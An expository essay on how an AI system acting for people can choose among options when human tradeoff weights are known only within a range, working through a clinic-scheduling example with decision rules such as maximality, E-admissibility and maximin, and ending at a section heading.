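# How an AI should act when human tradeoffs are known only within a range

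## Why human choices often fix tradeoff weights only within a region

An AI system that acts for people usually has to give up some of one good to get more of another. For example, a system that allots clinic appointments can cut the average wait by favouring the districts with the most spare capacity, but this widens the gap between well-served and badly served districts. To choose between such plans, the system needs a rate at which people would trade shorter waits against equality between districts. Decision analysts write these rates as weights, one number for each good. What people say and do rules out some sets of weights but usually leaves a region of others that fit the evidence equally well.

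Three fields have studied how to act when tradeoff weights are known only within a region. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operational research, helps organisations choose when their objectives conflict. Preference elicitation studies which questions bring out what a person wants. Reward learning, a part of machine learning, uses human behaviour or feedback to infer the reward function an AI system should maximise. The three fields use different terms but share much of their mathematics.

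### Options, criteria and scores

An *option* is one of the actions, plans or policies the AI can choose. A *criterion* is one of the things people care about in the outcome, such as shorter waiting times. Every option has a *score* on every criterion, from 0 to 1, and every criterion has a *weight*, which is how much a full step from 0 to 1 on that criterion counts. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. The value of option x is then

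v(x) = w₁ · score₁(x) + w₂ · score₂(x) + … + wₙ · scoreₙ(x).

If waiting time has a weight of 0.7 and equality 0.3, a plan that scores 0.6 on waiting time and 0.5 on equality has a value of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. Doubling every weight would not change the ranking of the options, so only the ratios between weights matter, and making them sum to 1 is a convention. With two criteria, a single number w, the weight on the first, is enough because the second weight is 1 − w.

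The additive form assumes that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another, without limit. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) points this out and suggests a partial remedy, setting an absolute minimum on a criterion and dropping any option below it. Most work on uncertain weights accepts the assumption because the alternatives are much harder to handle. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that if people's preferences can take any form in which more is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper also gives some evidence that the additive form fits. Participants compared possible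 results of a heart allocation policy, described by criteria such as deaths on the waiting list and equity, and the researchers fitted weights to their answers. Language models that also had the participants' written explanations predicted the answers no better than the fitted weights did. This is one study in one setting, but health care allocation is close to the kind of case at issue here.

### What a weight means

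A weight is a rate of exchange between criteria, though it is easy to misread as a measure of how important a criterion is. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value tradeoff as how much a decision maker must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another, and the weights in the formula above determine this amount. If the weights are 0.6 on waiting time and 0.4 on equality, a loss of 0.3 on equality lowers value by 0.12, and a gain of 0.2 on waiting time makes up for it.

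Such a rate depends on the scales. Suppose a score of 1 on waiting time means an average wait 30 days shorter than today's, and a score of 1 on equality means no gap between districts. The gain of 0.2 is then six days. If someone redraws the first scale so that a score of 1 means a saving of only 15 days, a full step on it is worth half as much as before. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.3 to 0.4, and after rescaling the weights are about 0.43 and 0.57. Waiting time now has the lower weight, although nobody's values have changed. We therefore can't say whether waiting time matters more than equality until the two ranges are fixed.

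The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, illustrates the point with a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps to tell the cars apart. The guide therefore recommends *swing weighting*. Participants give 100 points to the criterion on which the swing from the worst option to the best matters most, and 50 to one whose swing matters half as much. Asking people simply to rate importance works badly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) found in two experiments that importance ratings did not change at all with the range of outcomes. Weights from swing weighting and tradeoff questions did change, though less than the theory requires.

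In the car example, the options themselves set the ends of the scale. The Government Analysis Function calls this a local scale and contrasts it with a global scale, whose range the analyst fixes without looking at the options. The difference matters for an AI that meets new options every week, because its old weights keep their meaning on a global scale, such as 0 to 30 days saved, but lose it on a local scale whenever the best or worst option changes.

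### How evidence becomes a constraint

In the clinic example, w is the weight on waiting time saved and 1 − w is the weight on equality between districts. The person the system works for would choose a gain of 0.7 in waiting time (21 days) over a gain of 0.3 in equality. If this choice reflects the person's weights, then 0.7w ≥ 0.3(1 − w), so w ≥ 0.3. The same person would choose a gain of 0.8 in equality over a gain of 0.2 in waiting time, so 0.8(1 − w) ≥ 0.2w, and w ≤ 0.8. The weights consistent with both choices are exactly those from 0.3 to 0.8. This interval is the *feasible region*, the set of all weight vectors consistent with what people have said or done.

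The same holds in more dimensions when there are more than two criteria. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat each answer as a flat cut through the space of weights that rules out everything on one side. The weights left after several answers form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The cuts are flat only if value is linear in the weights, so Shi and Knox depend on the additive form here. They follow an older argument that designers can usually put any curvature into the criteria, for instance by scoring the square root of days saved.

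Other kinds of evidence work the same way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) tabulates common kinds of feedback in reward learning, each with its "feasible set", the reward functions it leaves possible. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) lists the direct statements about weights that decision analysts collect. The table below applies the main entries from both lists to the clinic. Each row is a separate example, and only the first is part of the running example.

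| Evidence | Condition it places on the weights | Clinic illustration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two outcomes | The chosen outcome has at least as high a value | 0.7 on waiting time over 0.3 on equality | w ≥ 0.3 |
| Demonstration assumed optimal | No available plan has a higher value | A human scheduler runs a plan scoring (0.3, 0.8) and passes over one scoring (0.9, 0.2) | w ≤ 0.5 |
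| Demonstration assumed near-optimal | No available plan is better by more than t | The same choice, with t = 0.12 | w ≤ 0.6 |
| Ranking of criteria | One weight is at least as large as another | A full step on waiting time matters at least as much as a full step on equality | w ≥ 0.5 |
| Interval statement | A weight lies between two limits | The weight on waiting time is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 ≤ w ≤ 0.6 |
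| Ranking with multiples | One weight is at least a given multiple of another | Equality counts at least half as much as speed | w ≤ 2/3 |

The two rows on demonstrations show how much the limit depends on the assumption about the demonstrator. An observer who assumes the scheduler is perfect sets the limit at 0.5, but one who allows for a small shortfall has to raise it to 0.6.

A single demonstration can also impose many constraints on the weights. A scheduler who picks one plan out of a hundred has in effect made ninety-nine comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with direct comparisons, corrections of the agent's actions, and presses of an emergency stop. If a person always picks what they consider better, all four kinds of feedback can be written as linear inequalities of the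 same form. Pressing the stop button, for example, expresses a preference for the agent standing still over carrying on. When each kind of feedback was limited to five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights and the stop button left the largest.

Lazzati and Metelli combine several pieces of evidence by intersecting their feasible sets, which leaves the rewards that satisfy every constraint. New evidence can only shrink this intersection or leave it unchanged. People also make mistakes, and a mistaken answer can exclude the right weights. Salo and Hämäläinen prefer to call such evidence incomplete rather than imprecise. "Incomplete" is a good word for it because the limits 0.3 and 0.8 are exact, but the further statements that would bring them closer together are missing.

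### Why more data may not close the region

The simplest reason a region stays wide is that people stop answering questions. Full elicitation takes time, and Salo and Hämäläinen add that people may distrust the result if they have to state more than they feel sure of. Participants in the heart transplant study answered about 40 comparisons on average, which is a lot to ask for every decision an AI might face.

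But a region can also remain even with unlimited data. If the clinic's records contain only the two comparisons above, a million repetitions of them still leave w anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data narrow it to a set of values, which may not shrink to a single value however much more data of the same kind they collect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the idea to reward functions. If two reward functions induce the same preferences, they write, "no amount of preference data can distinguish them". Demonstrations have the same weakness. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that moves from one place to another may like the destination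 or may dislike where it was.

Human choices leave the weights uncertain partly because of the environment in which people choose. Suppose the clinic system has a third criterion, the distance patients travel, and learns its weights in a compact city where every plan involves the same travel. Choices made there give no information about the weight of travel, which the system will need if it moves to a rural area where plans differ greatly in distance. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Feedback from one environment constrains the weights only along the differences between outcomes that can occur in it. If a second environment makes new differences possible, some wrong weights will fit everything in the first environment and fail in the second. They show the effect in two small grid worlds with the same features and the same true reward but different layouts. Even with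 unlimited feedback, one layout leaves a strictly larger region of possible weights than the other. They propose gathering feedback in several well-chosen environments.

Some methods can narrow the region to a point, or close to one, but each has a drawback. Shi and Knox construct hypothetical outcomes for the person to compare instead of waiting for informative choices to turn up. They choose each comparison so that the answer cuts the region where it is most useful, and continue until the region is as small as the designer wants. This requires a person who is willing to answer and can do so reliably when the two outcomes are almost equally good.

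A second way is to ask how much the person prefers one outcome to another. If the person says that the 0.7 gain in waiting time is worth exactly twice the 0.3 gain in equality, then 0.7w = 0.6(1 − w), so this single answer fixes w at about 0.46. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result: with an additive reward over p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples of behaviour can be enough, provided they state the degree of preference. The paper adds that, in practice, designers seldom know whether the reward really is additive or which comparisons to choose, and they need many more.

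The third way uses the person's inconsistency. In a common model of noisy choice, the Boltzmann model, the odds of picking one outcome over another are e^(βd), where d is the difference in value and β is how reliably the person picks the better one. For the first clinic comparison, d is 0.7w − 0.3(1 − w), or w − 0.3. If the person picks the waiting-time gain in 73 per cent of many trials and β is 5, then d is about 0.2 and w is about 0.5. With unlimited noisy choices, an analyst can therefore recover the sizes of differences in value, while choices made without error would show only their order. Skalse and colleagues prove this and stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In the clinic example, if β is 10 instead of 5, the same 73 per cent gives a w of about 0.4. Much of the precision in a single weight estimated this way comes from the model of error and not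 from the person.

Uncertainty about the weights often doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function need not be uniquely identified if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. Whether they do depends on the options, and a small change in weights can reverse a ranking. In the worked example in the UK government's guide, the first option beats the third by 85 points to 78.5 when the four criteria have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, but loses by 82.5 to 83 when the weights are 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent. In a simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, an observer with six pieces of feedback about an imaginary road user could infer only that her preference for one driving policy over another lay between −0.62 and 1.02 (its true value was 0.39), and so could not tell which policy she preferred.

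### Regions that someone states on purpose

A region can come from an inexact instruction as well as from a shortage of data. A health authority might instruct the clinic system that equality counts at least half as much as speed, without giving an exact weight, because its board agrees on nothing more precise or because it wants to leave room for local managers. In symbols, 1 − w ≥ 0.5w, so w can be at most 2/3. On the scales used here, the instruction means that closing the whole gap between districts is worth at least 15 days off the average wait. If the waiting-time scale ended at 15 days, the same instruction would mean at least 7.5 days. The authority therefore has to state the scales along with the instruction to make its meaning clear.

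### The clinic example

Suppose the clinic system has only the person's two comparisons, which place w between 0.3 and 0.8, and must choose one of four plans. Plan A aims only for speed. Plan B closes nine tenths of the gap between districts and saves three days. Plan C does moderately well on both criteria. Plan D closes slightly more of the gap than B but saves no time.

| Option | Score on waiting time | Score on equality | Value at weight w | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.8 |
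|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8w | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 − 0.92w | 0.644 | 0.184 |

A and B tie at w = 0.5, where each is worth 0.5. A is better above that weight and B is better below it. C is worth the same at every weight.

The person's answers allow weights on both sides of the tie and don't make either side more likely. Views differ on whether the AI may choose on such evidence or should consult the person again first. If it may choose, views also differ on whether it should judge each option by its worst possible value, the most that could be lost by choosing it over a better one, or its average value across the region.

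## Ruling out only what the whole region rules out

The most restrained way to use the clinic's evidence is to accept a ranking of two plans only if it holds at every weight from 0.3 to 0.8. Plan B is worth more than plan D at all of these weights, so the system should not choose D. Plan A is worth more than B at some weights and less at others, so on this view the system cannot rank the two and may choose either.

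The argument for this view is that the person's two answers favour no weight in the region over another, so a system that ranks A above B must be relying on something the person hasn't told it. Salo and Hämäläinen also point out that a ranking that holds at every feasible weight will survive any further statements, because these can only narrow the region. A ranking based on one assumed weight could be overturned. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. The best bet changes at 40 per cent and again at 67 per cent, so an adviser who assumes a single figure is in effect choosing the bet.

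The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a *maximal* option, one that is not judged worse than any other, even if nobody can show that it is at least as good as all of them. The donkey in the old story starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better, though either would have saved it. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) adds that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, goes further and concludes that any decision rule that respects dominance should count as rational, because an agent needs to choose reasonably among the options it actually faces, not show that its choices would be consistent across options it will never face.

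Two plans that the system can't rank differ from two plans that tie. If A and B were exactly equal in value, any improvement to B would make it the better plan. Suppose B saved six days instead of three. The new plan would be better than the old B at every weight, but at w = 0.8 it would be worth only 0.34, against 0.8 for A, and the system still could not rank it against A.

Gaps in a ranking need not be a sign of confusion either. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, show that a set of expected utilities can represent incomplete preferences, provided the preferences satisfy certain axioms. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that someone who accepts only bets that beat not betting at every probability in the set can never end up with a combination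 of bets that is certain to lose. (Long runs of permissible swaps raise a separate difficulty.)

### Three rules of different strength

There are three common ways to make this view precise. Here, v(x, w) is the value of option x at weight vector w, and W is the feasible region.

| Rule | Condition for keeping option x | Plans kept in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | No option y has a lowest value over W above the highest value of x over W | A, B, C, D |
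| Maximality | No option y has v(y, w) ≥ v(x, w) at every w in W, with > at one or more | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | At some single w in W, v(x, w) ≥ v(y, w) for every option y | A, B |

Interval dominance rules out a plan only if its highest value is below another plan's lowest value. C has the highest minimum of the four plans, 0.42, and each of the others exceeds 0.42 at some feasible weight, so all four stay. The rule excludes so little because it compares values taken at different weights. For example, it compares D's value of 0.644 at w = 0.3 with B's value of 0.26 at w = 0.8, though no single weight gives both.

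Maximality compares two plans at the same weight. The value of B minus that of D is 0.12w − 0.02, which rises from 0.016 at w = 0.3 to 0.076 at w = 0.8. B therefore dominates D, even though D scores higher on equality (0.92 against 0.9). D would be the best of the four plans at any weight below 1/6, but the person's first answer excludes every weight below 0.3.

C survives because no single plan beats it across the whole range. It is better than A at weights below 0.42 and better than B at weights above 0.6. These ranges don't overlap, so C doesn't beat both at any weight. Maximality allows a different weight against each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires one weight that works against all of them. In *Archimedean Choice Functions*, De Bock (2020) writes the two rules as formulas that differ only in this respect.

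Troffaes proves that the rules are nested. If an option is best at some weight, no rival can beat it at every weight, so every E-admissible option is maximal. If a rival's lowest value is above an option's highest, the rival beats it at every weight, so every maximal option passes interval dominance. But if the clinic's region stretched down to exactly w = 1/6, D would tie with B there and count as E-admissible, even though B would still dominate it. Troffaes avoids this case by requiring a dominating option to be strictly better at every weight in the region.

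### From probabilities to weights

Much of this work comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. The expected value of a bet is

p₁ · payoff₁ + p₂ · payoff₂ + … + pₙ · payoffₙ,

where the probabilities are never negative and sum to 1. This is the formula for additive value with probabilities in place of weights, possible states of the world in place of criteria, and payoffs in place of scores. Any result that depends only on this linear form therefore holds for weights as well.

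Isaac Levi, the philosopher who introduced E-admissibility, also applied it to values. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, allows a person to have a set of permissible utility functions alongside a set of permissible probabilities, and requires a choice to be best according to at least one permissible valuation. Decision analysts started from weights and reached similar tests. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, asks whether a person's earlier statements imply that one outcome is better than another, and whether any utility function consistent with those statements makes a given outcome best. The second test, called potential optimality, is the same as E-admissibility. Preference programming, Salo and Hämäläinen's name for the general approach, also begins by removing dominated options.

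The analogy between weights and probabilities has limits. Only one state of the world comes about, and people can often observe which one. But all the criteria count at once, and an AI can't learn the right weights by waiting for a later event. Weights also change when someone changes a criterion's scale, while the probability of rain doesn't depend on how anyone measures the payoffs.

Another limit concerns risk. The theory for probabilities normally measures payoffs on a scale where an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth as much as a certain 0.5. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, trace this linearity assumption through the standard theory and recall that it conflicts with the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between risks. The clinic's two comparisons were between certain outcomes, so they show how the person trades waiting time against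 equality but not how the person would value a gamble between two plans. If the weights and the probabilities of the outcomes are both uncertain, value contains products of the two, so it is no longer linear in all the unknowns taken together.

### How to test the options

To test whether x dominates y, a program looks for the weights least favourable to x:

minimise w₁ · (score₁(x) − score₁(y)) + … + wₙ · (scoreₙ(x) − scoreₙ(y)) over all w in W.

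If the minimum is above zero, x is better at every feasible weight. If it is exactly zero, maximising the same difference shows whether x is ever strictly better. The difference and the constraints from people's answers are both linear in the weights, so this is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many criteria. With two criteria, the software is unnecessary because a straight line over an interval is lowest at one of the ends. Comparing B with D therefore only requires checking w = 0.3 and w = 0.8.

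The test for E-admissibility looks for one weight vector at which x does at least as well as every rival. It helps to include a margin t:

maximise t over all w in W, subject to v(x, w) − v(y, w) ≥ t for every rival y.

The option is E-admissible if the largest possible t is zero or more. For C, the largest t is −0.08, at w = 0.5, where A and B are both worth 0.5. So C is at least 0.08 short of the best plan whatever the weight. Checking only the ends of the region can miss an E-admissible option. If C scored 0.52 on both criteria, it would be the best plan at weights between 0.475 and 0.52 but not at 0.3 or 0.8.

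The rules need different amounts of computation. *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) explains that interval dominance takes 2k − 1 linear programs for k options: one for each option's lowest value, and one for the highest value of each option except the one with the best lowest value, which passes automatically. Maximality takes up to k² − k because it compares options in pairs. E-admissibility takes only k, though each has an extra constraint for every rival. With 100 plans, interval dominance takes 199 programs, maximality up to 9,900 and E-admissibility 100. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first as a quick filter, since it never removes an option that either of the other rules would keep.

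### Whether plan C is a permissible choice

Levi would forbid C because, at every weight that might be right, either A or B is better. He compares choosing such an option to believing a proposition one has already ruled out.

He also objects that maximality ignores the size of the differences in value. Suppose you can take one of two gambles on opposite events, or decline both, and you know nothing about how likely the events are. Each gamble wins $55 if its event happens and loses $45 otherwise. Whatever the probabilities, one of the gambles has an expected gain of at least $5, so declining is never best. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, declining is best when the events are about equally likely. E-admissibility rules out declining in the first case and allows it in the second, but maximality permits all three options in both cases.

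On the other side, Levi names Sen and the statistician Peter Walley among those who accept maximality. The clinic example gives a practical reason for their position. Some plan is better than C, but the evidence doesn't show which, so it supports neither the move to A nor the move to B. If the system moves from C to A and the right weight is 0.3, the person loses 0.12. If it moves to B and the right weight is 0.8, the person loses 0.16. Salo and Hämäläinen raise a similar concern about recommending only potentially optimal options, which they call a rather optimistic stance. A method that does this can never recommend an option that does reasonably well across the whole region but is best nowhere.

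Another odd consequence of E-admissibility is that C would be permissible if the clinic had to choose between only A and C, or only B and C, but is impermissible when all three plans are available. Levi accepts this, because choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit anyone to the claim that it is best at every weight. Manski's argument also supports accepting it, since on his view consistency between the choice people face and choices they don't face doesn't matter. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a compromise in which an option may rely on different weights against different rivals, provided the gap between those weights is no larger than a limit the analyst sets. C needs a weight of 0.42 or less against A and 0.6 or more against B, so it would pass only if the analyst allowed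 a gap of at least 0.18.

Random choice can remove the disagreement between the two rules. If the system may toss a fair coin between A and B, and the toss is worth the average of their values, then the toss is worth at least 0.48 at every feasible weight. It therefore dominates C, so maximality excludes C as well. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that if the region is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, any option that is best nowhere is worse at every point of the region than some random mixture of options that are each best somewhere. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore keep the same options when all mixtures are available, as Walley had already shown. The two rules can still disagree if the region is not closed, and Schervish and colleagues construct an example in which part of the edge is missing.

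Levi doubts that this settles much. He thinks it is rare for every mixture to be available, and that if it were the rule, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. The clinic system could easily generate a random number, but a health authority might refuse to decide by lot how long patients wait. Averaging the values also assumes that the weights apply to gambles, which the person's answers don't establish. If the authority accepts both the coin toss and that assumption, C is hard to defend. If it rejects either, the dispute remains, and not knowing which option is better is still a reason to stay with C.

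### When several options remain

The main objection to all three rules is that they may exclude very little and leave the system without an answer. In Troffaes's coin example, interval dominance removes one of the six bets, maximality two and E-admissibility three. Salo and Hämäläinen observe that dominance is unlikely to identify a most preferred option when the region is large, and that analysts then need another decision rule or some other way to choose, such as negotiation. In the clinic example, even the strictest of the three rules leaves both A and B, one of which does nothing for equality and the other almost nothing for waiting times.

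Defenders reply that the evidence really is this weak, and that a rule which always selects one option must rely partly on something other than evidence. Troffaes notes that under all three rules, narrowing the set of probabilities never leaves more options. By contrast, choosing the option with the best worst case usually gives a single answer even in complete ignorance. That answer must come partly from an attitude to risk or loss, because no information is available to determine it.

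I think this reply correctly describes what the data support, but it doesn't show that an AI may pick A or B by itself.

De Bock distinguishes two readings of the options that a rule keeps. The first is that each of them is chosen. The second, which De Bock favours, is that the available information isn't enough to rank them, so the rule only tells us that the other options are rejected. The difference hardly matters for Sen's donkey, which has to feed itself, but a system that acts for someone else can sometimes let that person choose among the remaining options.

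An AI can also use the remaining options to decide what to ask. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a handwritten reward function and correct it with a person's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Their method normally compares the best policy under the corrected reward with a reference policy supplied in advance. One version also computes an "undominated" set of policies that could still be best given the answers so far. If either policy falls outside this set, or the two differ too little to be informative, the algorithm instead compares the two policies in the set whose difference is most uncertain. They prove that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the total value lost during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

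Their formula keeps a policy if, for each rival taken separately, the policy scores at least as high as that rival under some plausible reward. This is maximality, although they describe the policies it keeps as potentially optimal. They turned this filter off in their experiments, which simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing, traffic and a small gridworld, because computing the set of undominated policies was intractable for such complex rewards. The good results in those experiments are therefore not evidence for or against using undominated sets.

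If the system must pick one option, Levi allows it to choose among the E-admissible options by a secondary criterion, such as the highest worst value. This criterion reflects a further part of the chooser's values, not a judgment about which weights are right. In the clinic it selects A, whose worst value is 0.3, over B, whose worst value is 0.26. Walley would allow the same criterion among the maximal options, where it selects C. The choice of criterion can decide the outcome, and Salo and Hämäläinen warn that members of a group may press for whichever rule favours the option they already want, so they recommend agreeing on the rule in advance.

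## Choosing the option with the best worst case

Levi would look at an option's lowest value only as a secondary test, to choose among options that are already E-admissible. *Maximin* makes it the whole rule. The system finds each option's lowest value anywhere in the feasible region W and picks the option for which this figure is highest:

maximise over options x: the minimum of v(x, w) over all w in W.

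In the clinic, maximin picks plan C.

### The appeal of a guarantee

Supporters of maximin point out that it requires only the region, with no judgement about which weights in it are more likely. Maximin chooses C, which guarantees the person a value of at least 0.42 whichever weight in the region is right. Every other plan on the list has a lower minimum.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, argue for this approach when the stakes are high. Their main example is allocating housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units became available in a year. Officials there could choose between two allocation policies but found it very hard to state a full set of preferences. Because a survey usually has room for only about ten comparisons, Vayanos and colleagues prefer a set of possible weights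 to a probability distribution that somebody would have to estimate. They also allow for mistaken answers by adding bounded errors to the constraints, which widens the set of possible weights and so cannot raise the guarantee and may lower it.

The rule comes from statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed judging a statistical procedure by its greatest expected loss, treating the choice as a game against nature. Troffaes describes the version for imprecise probabilities as the same kind of game, in which nature picks the distribution that gives the lowest expected gain and the decision maker picks the option that does best against it. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences lead to this behaviour. One of their conditions is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mixture of two options the person ranks equally is never worse than either. Another is certainty-independence,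 meaning that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes their ranking.

### One linear program

If there are only a few options, a program can find each option's lowest value separately and compare the results. This doesn't work when the options form a continuum, such as all the ways of dividing a budget. Robust optimisation, the branch of operational research that studies decisions under worst-case assumptions, instead replaces the problem of finding an option's lowest value with its *dual*, a maximisation problem that has the same answer.

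Suppose the answer to question j gives the constraint gⱼ₁w₁ + … + gⱼₙwₙ ≥ hⱼ, and there are m such answers. As long as some weight vector satisfies all of them, the lowest value of x equals the solution of this problem:

maximise α + h₁λ₁ + … + hₘλₘ

subject to α + g₁ᵢλ₁ + … + gₘᵢλₘ ≤ scoreᵢ(x) for every criterion i, with every λⱼ ≥ 0.

The outer problem maximises over x and the inner one now maximises over α and the λs, so the two can be combined into a single maximisation. If the scores are linear in x, this is a linear program.

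In the clinic, each of the person's two answers accepts a trade between waiting time and equality. Both hs are zero, so the dual is

maximise α

subject to α + 0.7λ₁ − 0.2λ₂ ≤ score on waiting time

and α − 0.3λ₁ + 0.8λ₂ ≤ score on equality.

The solution breaks each plan's scores into a uniform score of α plus an amount λ of each trade the person has accepted. Plan A scores (1, 0), which is (0.3, 0.3) plus the first trade once, so it is worth at least 0.3. Plan B scores (0.1, 0.9), which is (0.26, 0.26) plus 0.8 of the second trade. Plan C needs neither trade. The λs therefore show which answers each guarantee depends on. If the person withdrew the first answer, A's guarantee would fall to zero, but C's would stay at 0.42 even if both answers were mistaken. Troffaes gives the same dual for probabilities, where the λs are quantities of bets bought at prices the person has accepted.

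### How a mixture beats plan C

A fair coin toss between A and B already beats C on average, and the linear program can find the best lottery over the plans. If q(X) is the probability of choosing plan X, the right-hand sides become the average scores, which are q(A) + 0.1q(B) + 0.42q(C) on waiting time and 0.9q(B) + 0.42q(C) + 0.92q(D) on equality. The best lottery chooses plan A with probability 4/9 and plan B with probability 5/9. It scores 0.5 on average on both criteria, so at every weight it is worth 0.5, which is 0.08 more than C.

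John von Neumann's minimax theorem explains the figure. If an opponent trying to make the system do badly had to pick the weight first, they would pick w = 0.5, where A and B are each worth 0.5, because at any other weight one of them is worth more. The theorem states that a player who can mix options can guarantee as much by moving first as by moving second, so some mixture must be worth at least 0.5 whatever weight the opponent picks. Without mixing, the system can guarantee at most 0.42.

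The theorem also explains why maximin can pick an option that no feasible weight makes best. When all mixtures are available and the region is closed, the maximin choice is best, or tied for best, at the opponent's chosen weight, so it is E-admissible. The maximin choice from a short list of unmixed options may not be E-admissible. In Troffaes's coin example, maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, although at every permitted probability some other bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.4.

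But the mixture guarantees 0.5 only as an average over the possible draws. The clinic ends up running either A or B, and if it draws A and the right weight is 0.3, patients get a plan worth 0.3. C guarantees at least 0.42 for the plan patients actually get, which is a reason to keep C if the authority wants a guaranteed minimum for the outcome as well as for the average. If the clinic could run A in four months out of nine and B in the other five, and the scores simply averaged over the months, the mixture's 0.5 would apply to the outcome too.

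### When the options are policies or trained models

In reinforcement learning, an option is a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. There are usually far too many policies to list. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) deals with this by having a program play the game against the opponent many times. The program starts with equal weights on the features, which are the criteria in this setting. In each round, an ordinary planning algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights. The program then reduces the weight on every feature, with larger reductions where that policy did well. The final answer is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

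Syed and Schapire's game scores the learner relative to a human expert, so the learner maximises the lowest value of v(policy, w) − v(expert, w) over the possible weights w. By the minimax theorem, this maximum is never below zero, because a learner who knew the weights could always do at least as well as the expert. It can also be above zero, in which case the learner beats the expert. In a driving simulation, a fast expert who didn't mind collisions had 1.1 per second, as did an older method that copies the expert's feature totals. The new method had 0.5 at the same speed. It improved on the expert because it assumed that the sign of each feature was known, with speed counted as good and collisions and driving on the grass as bad. If designers aren't sure of a sign, they advise including the feature in both its original and its negated form. The most the learner can then guarantee is to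 match the expert, so it copies the expert's behaviour.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, apply maximin to the policy's own value, over a region of weights inferred from an expert's near-optimal demonstrations. They prove that the exact maximin policy, which may be a mixture of policies, can be found in polynomial time if a planner can solve problems with known weights in polynomial time. The proof uses a standard result in optimisation that a program that can find the best point of a convex set in any direction can also be used to test whether a given point belongs to the set. The planner can therefore be used to check whether a combination of scores is achievable without listing the policies.

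In one experiment, an expert moved through a small grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a larger grid that included a fifth. The learner had no evidence limiting how bad the fifth type might be, so the maximin policy avoided it completely. In a second experiment, the learner had to balance a pole on a cart with two unfamiliar blocks on the track. After demonstrations from an expert who had encountered only the first block, the learner avoided both. When it also received demonstrations from an expert who had worked with the second block, it moved more freely on that side. Maximin produces this caution without a special rule for unfamiliar things, but it also makes the system avoid harmless or useful things until it has evidence about them.

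For language models, the minimax theorem allows a different procedure, in which a developer first finds the least favourable reward function and then trains a policy on it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that the policy that is optimal for that reward function also solves the maximin problem, provided that the policy may assign any probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt and the set of possible reward functions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). But a real network has a fixed number of parameters, so it may be unable to reproduce a given mixture of two policies. For this reason, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls closure under mixing an idealisation for any single model. Without closure, the order of play can matter, as it does for the four unmixed plans in the clinic.

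### Unknown utility curves

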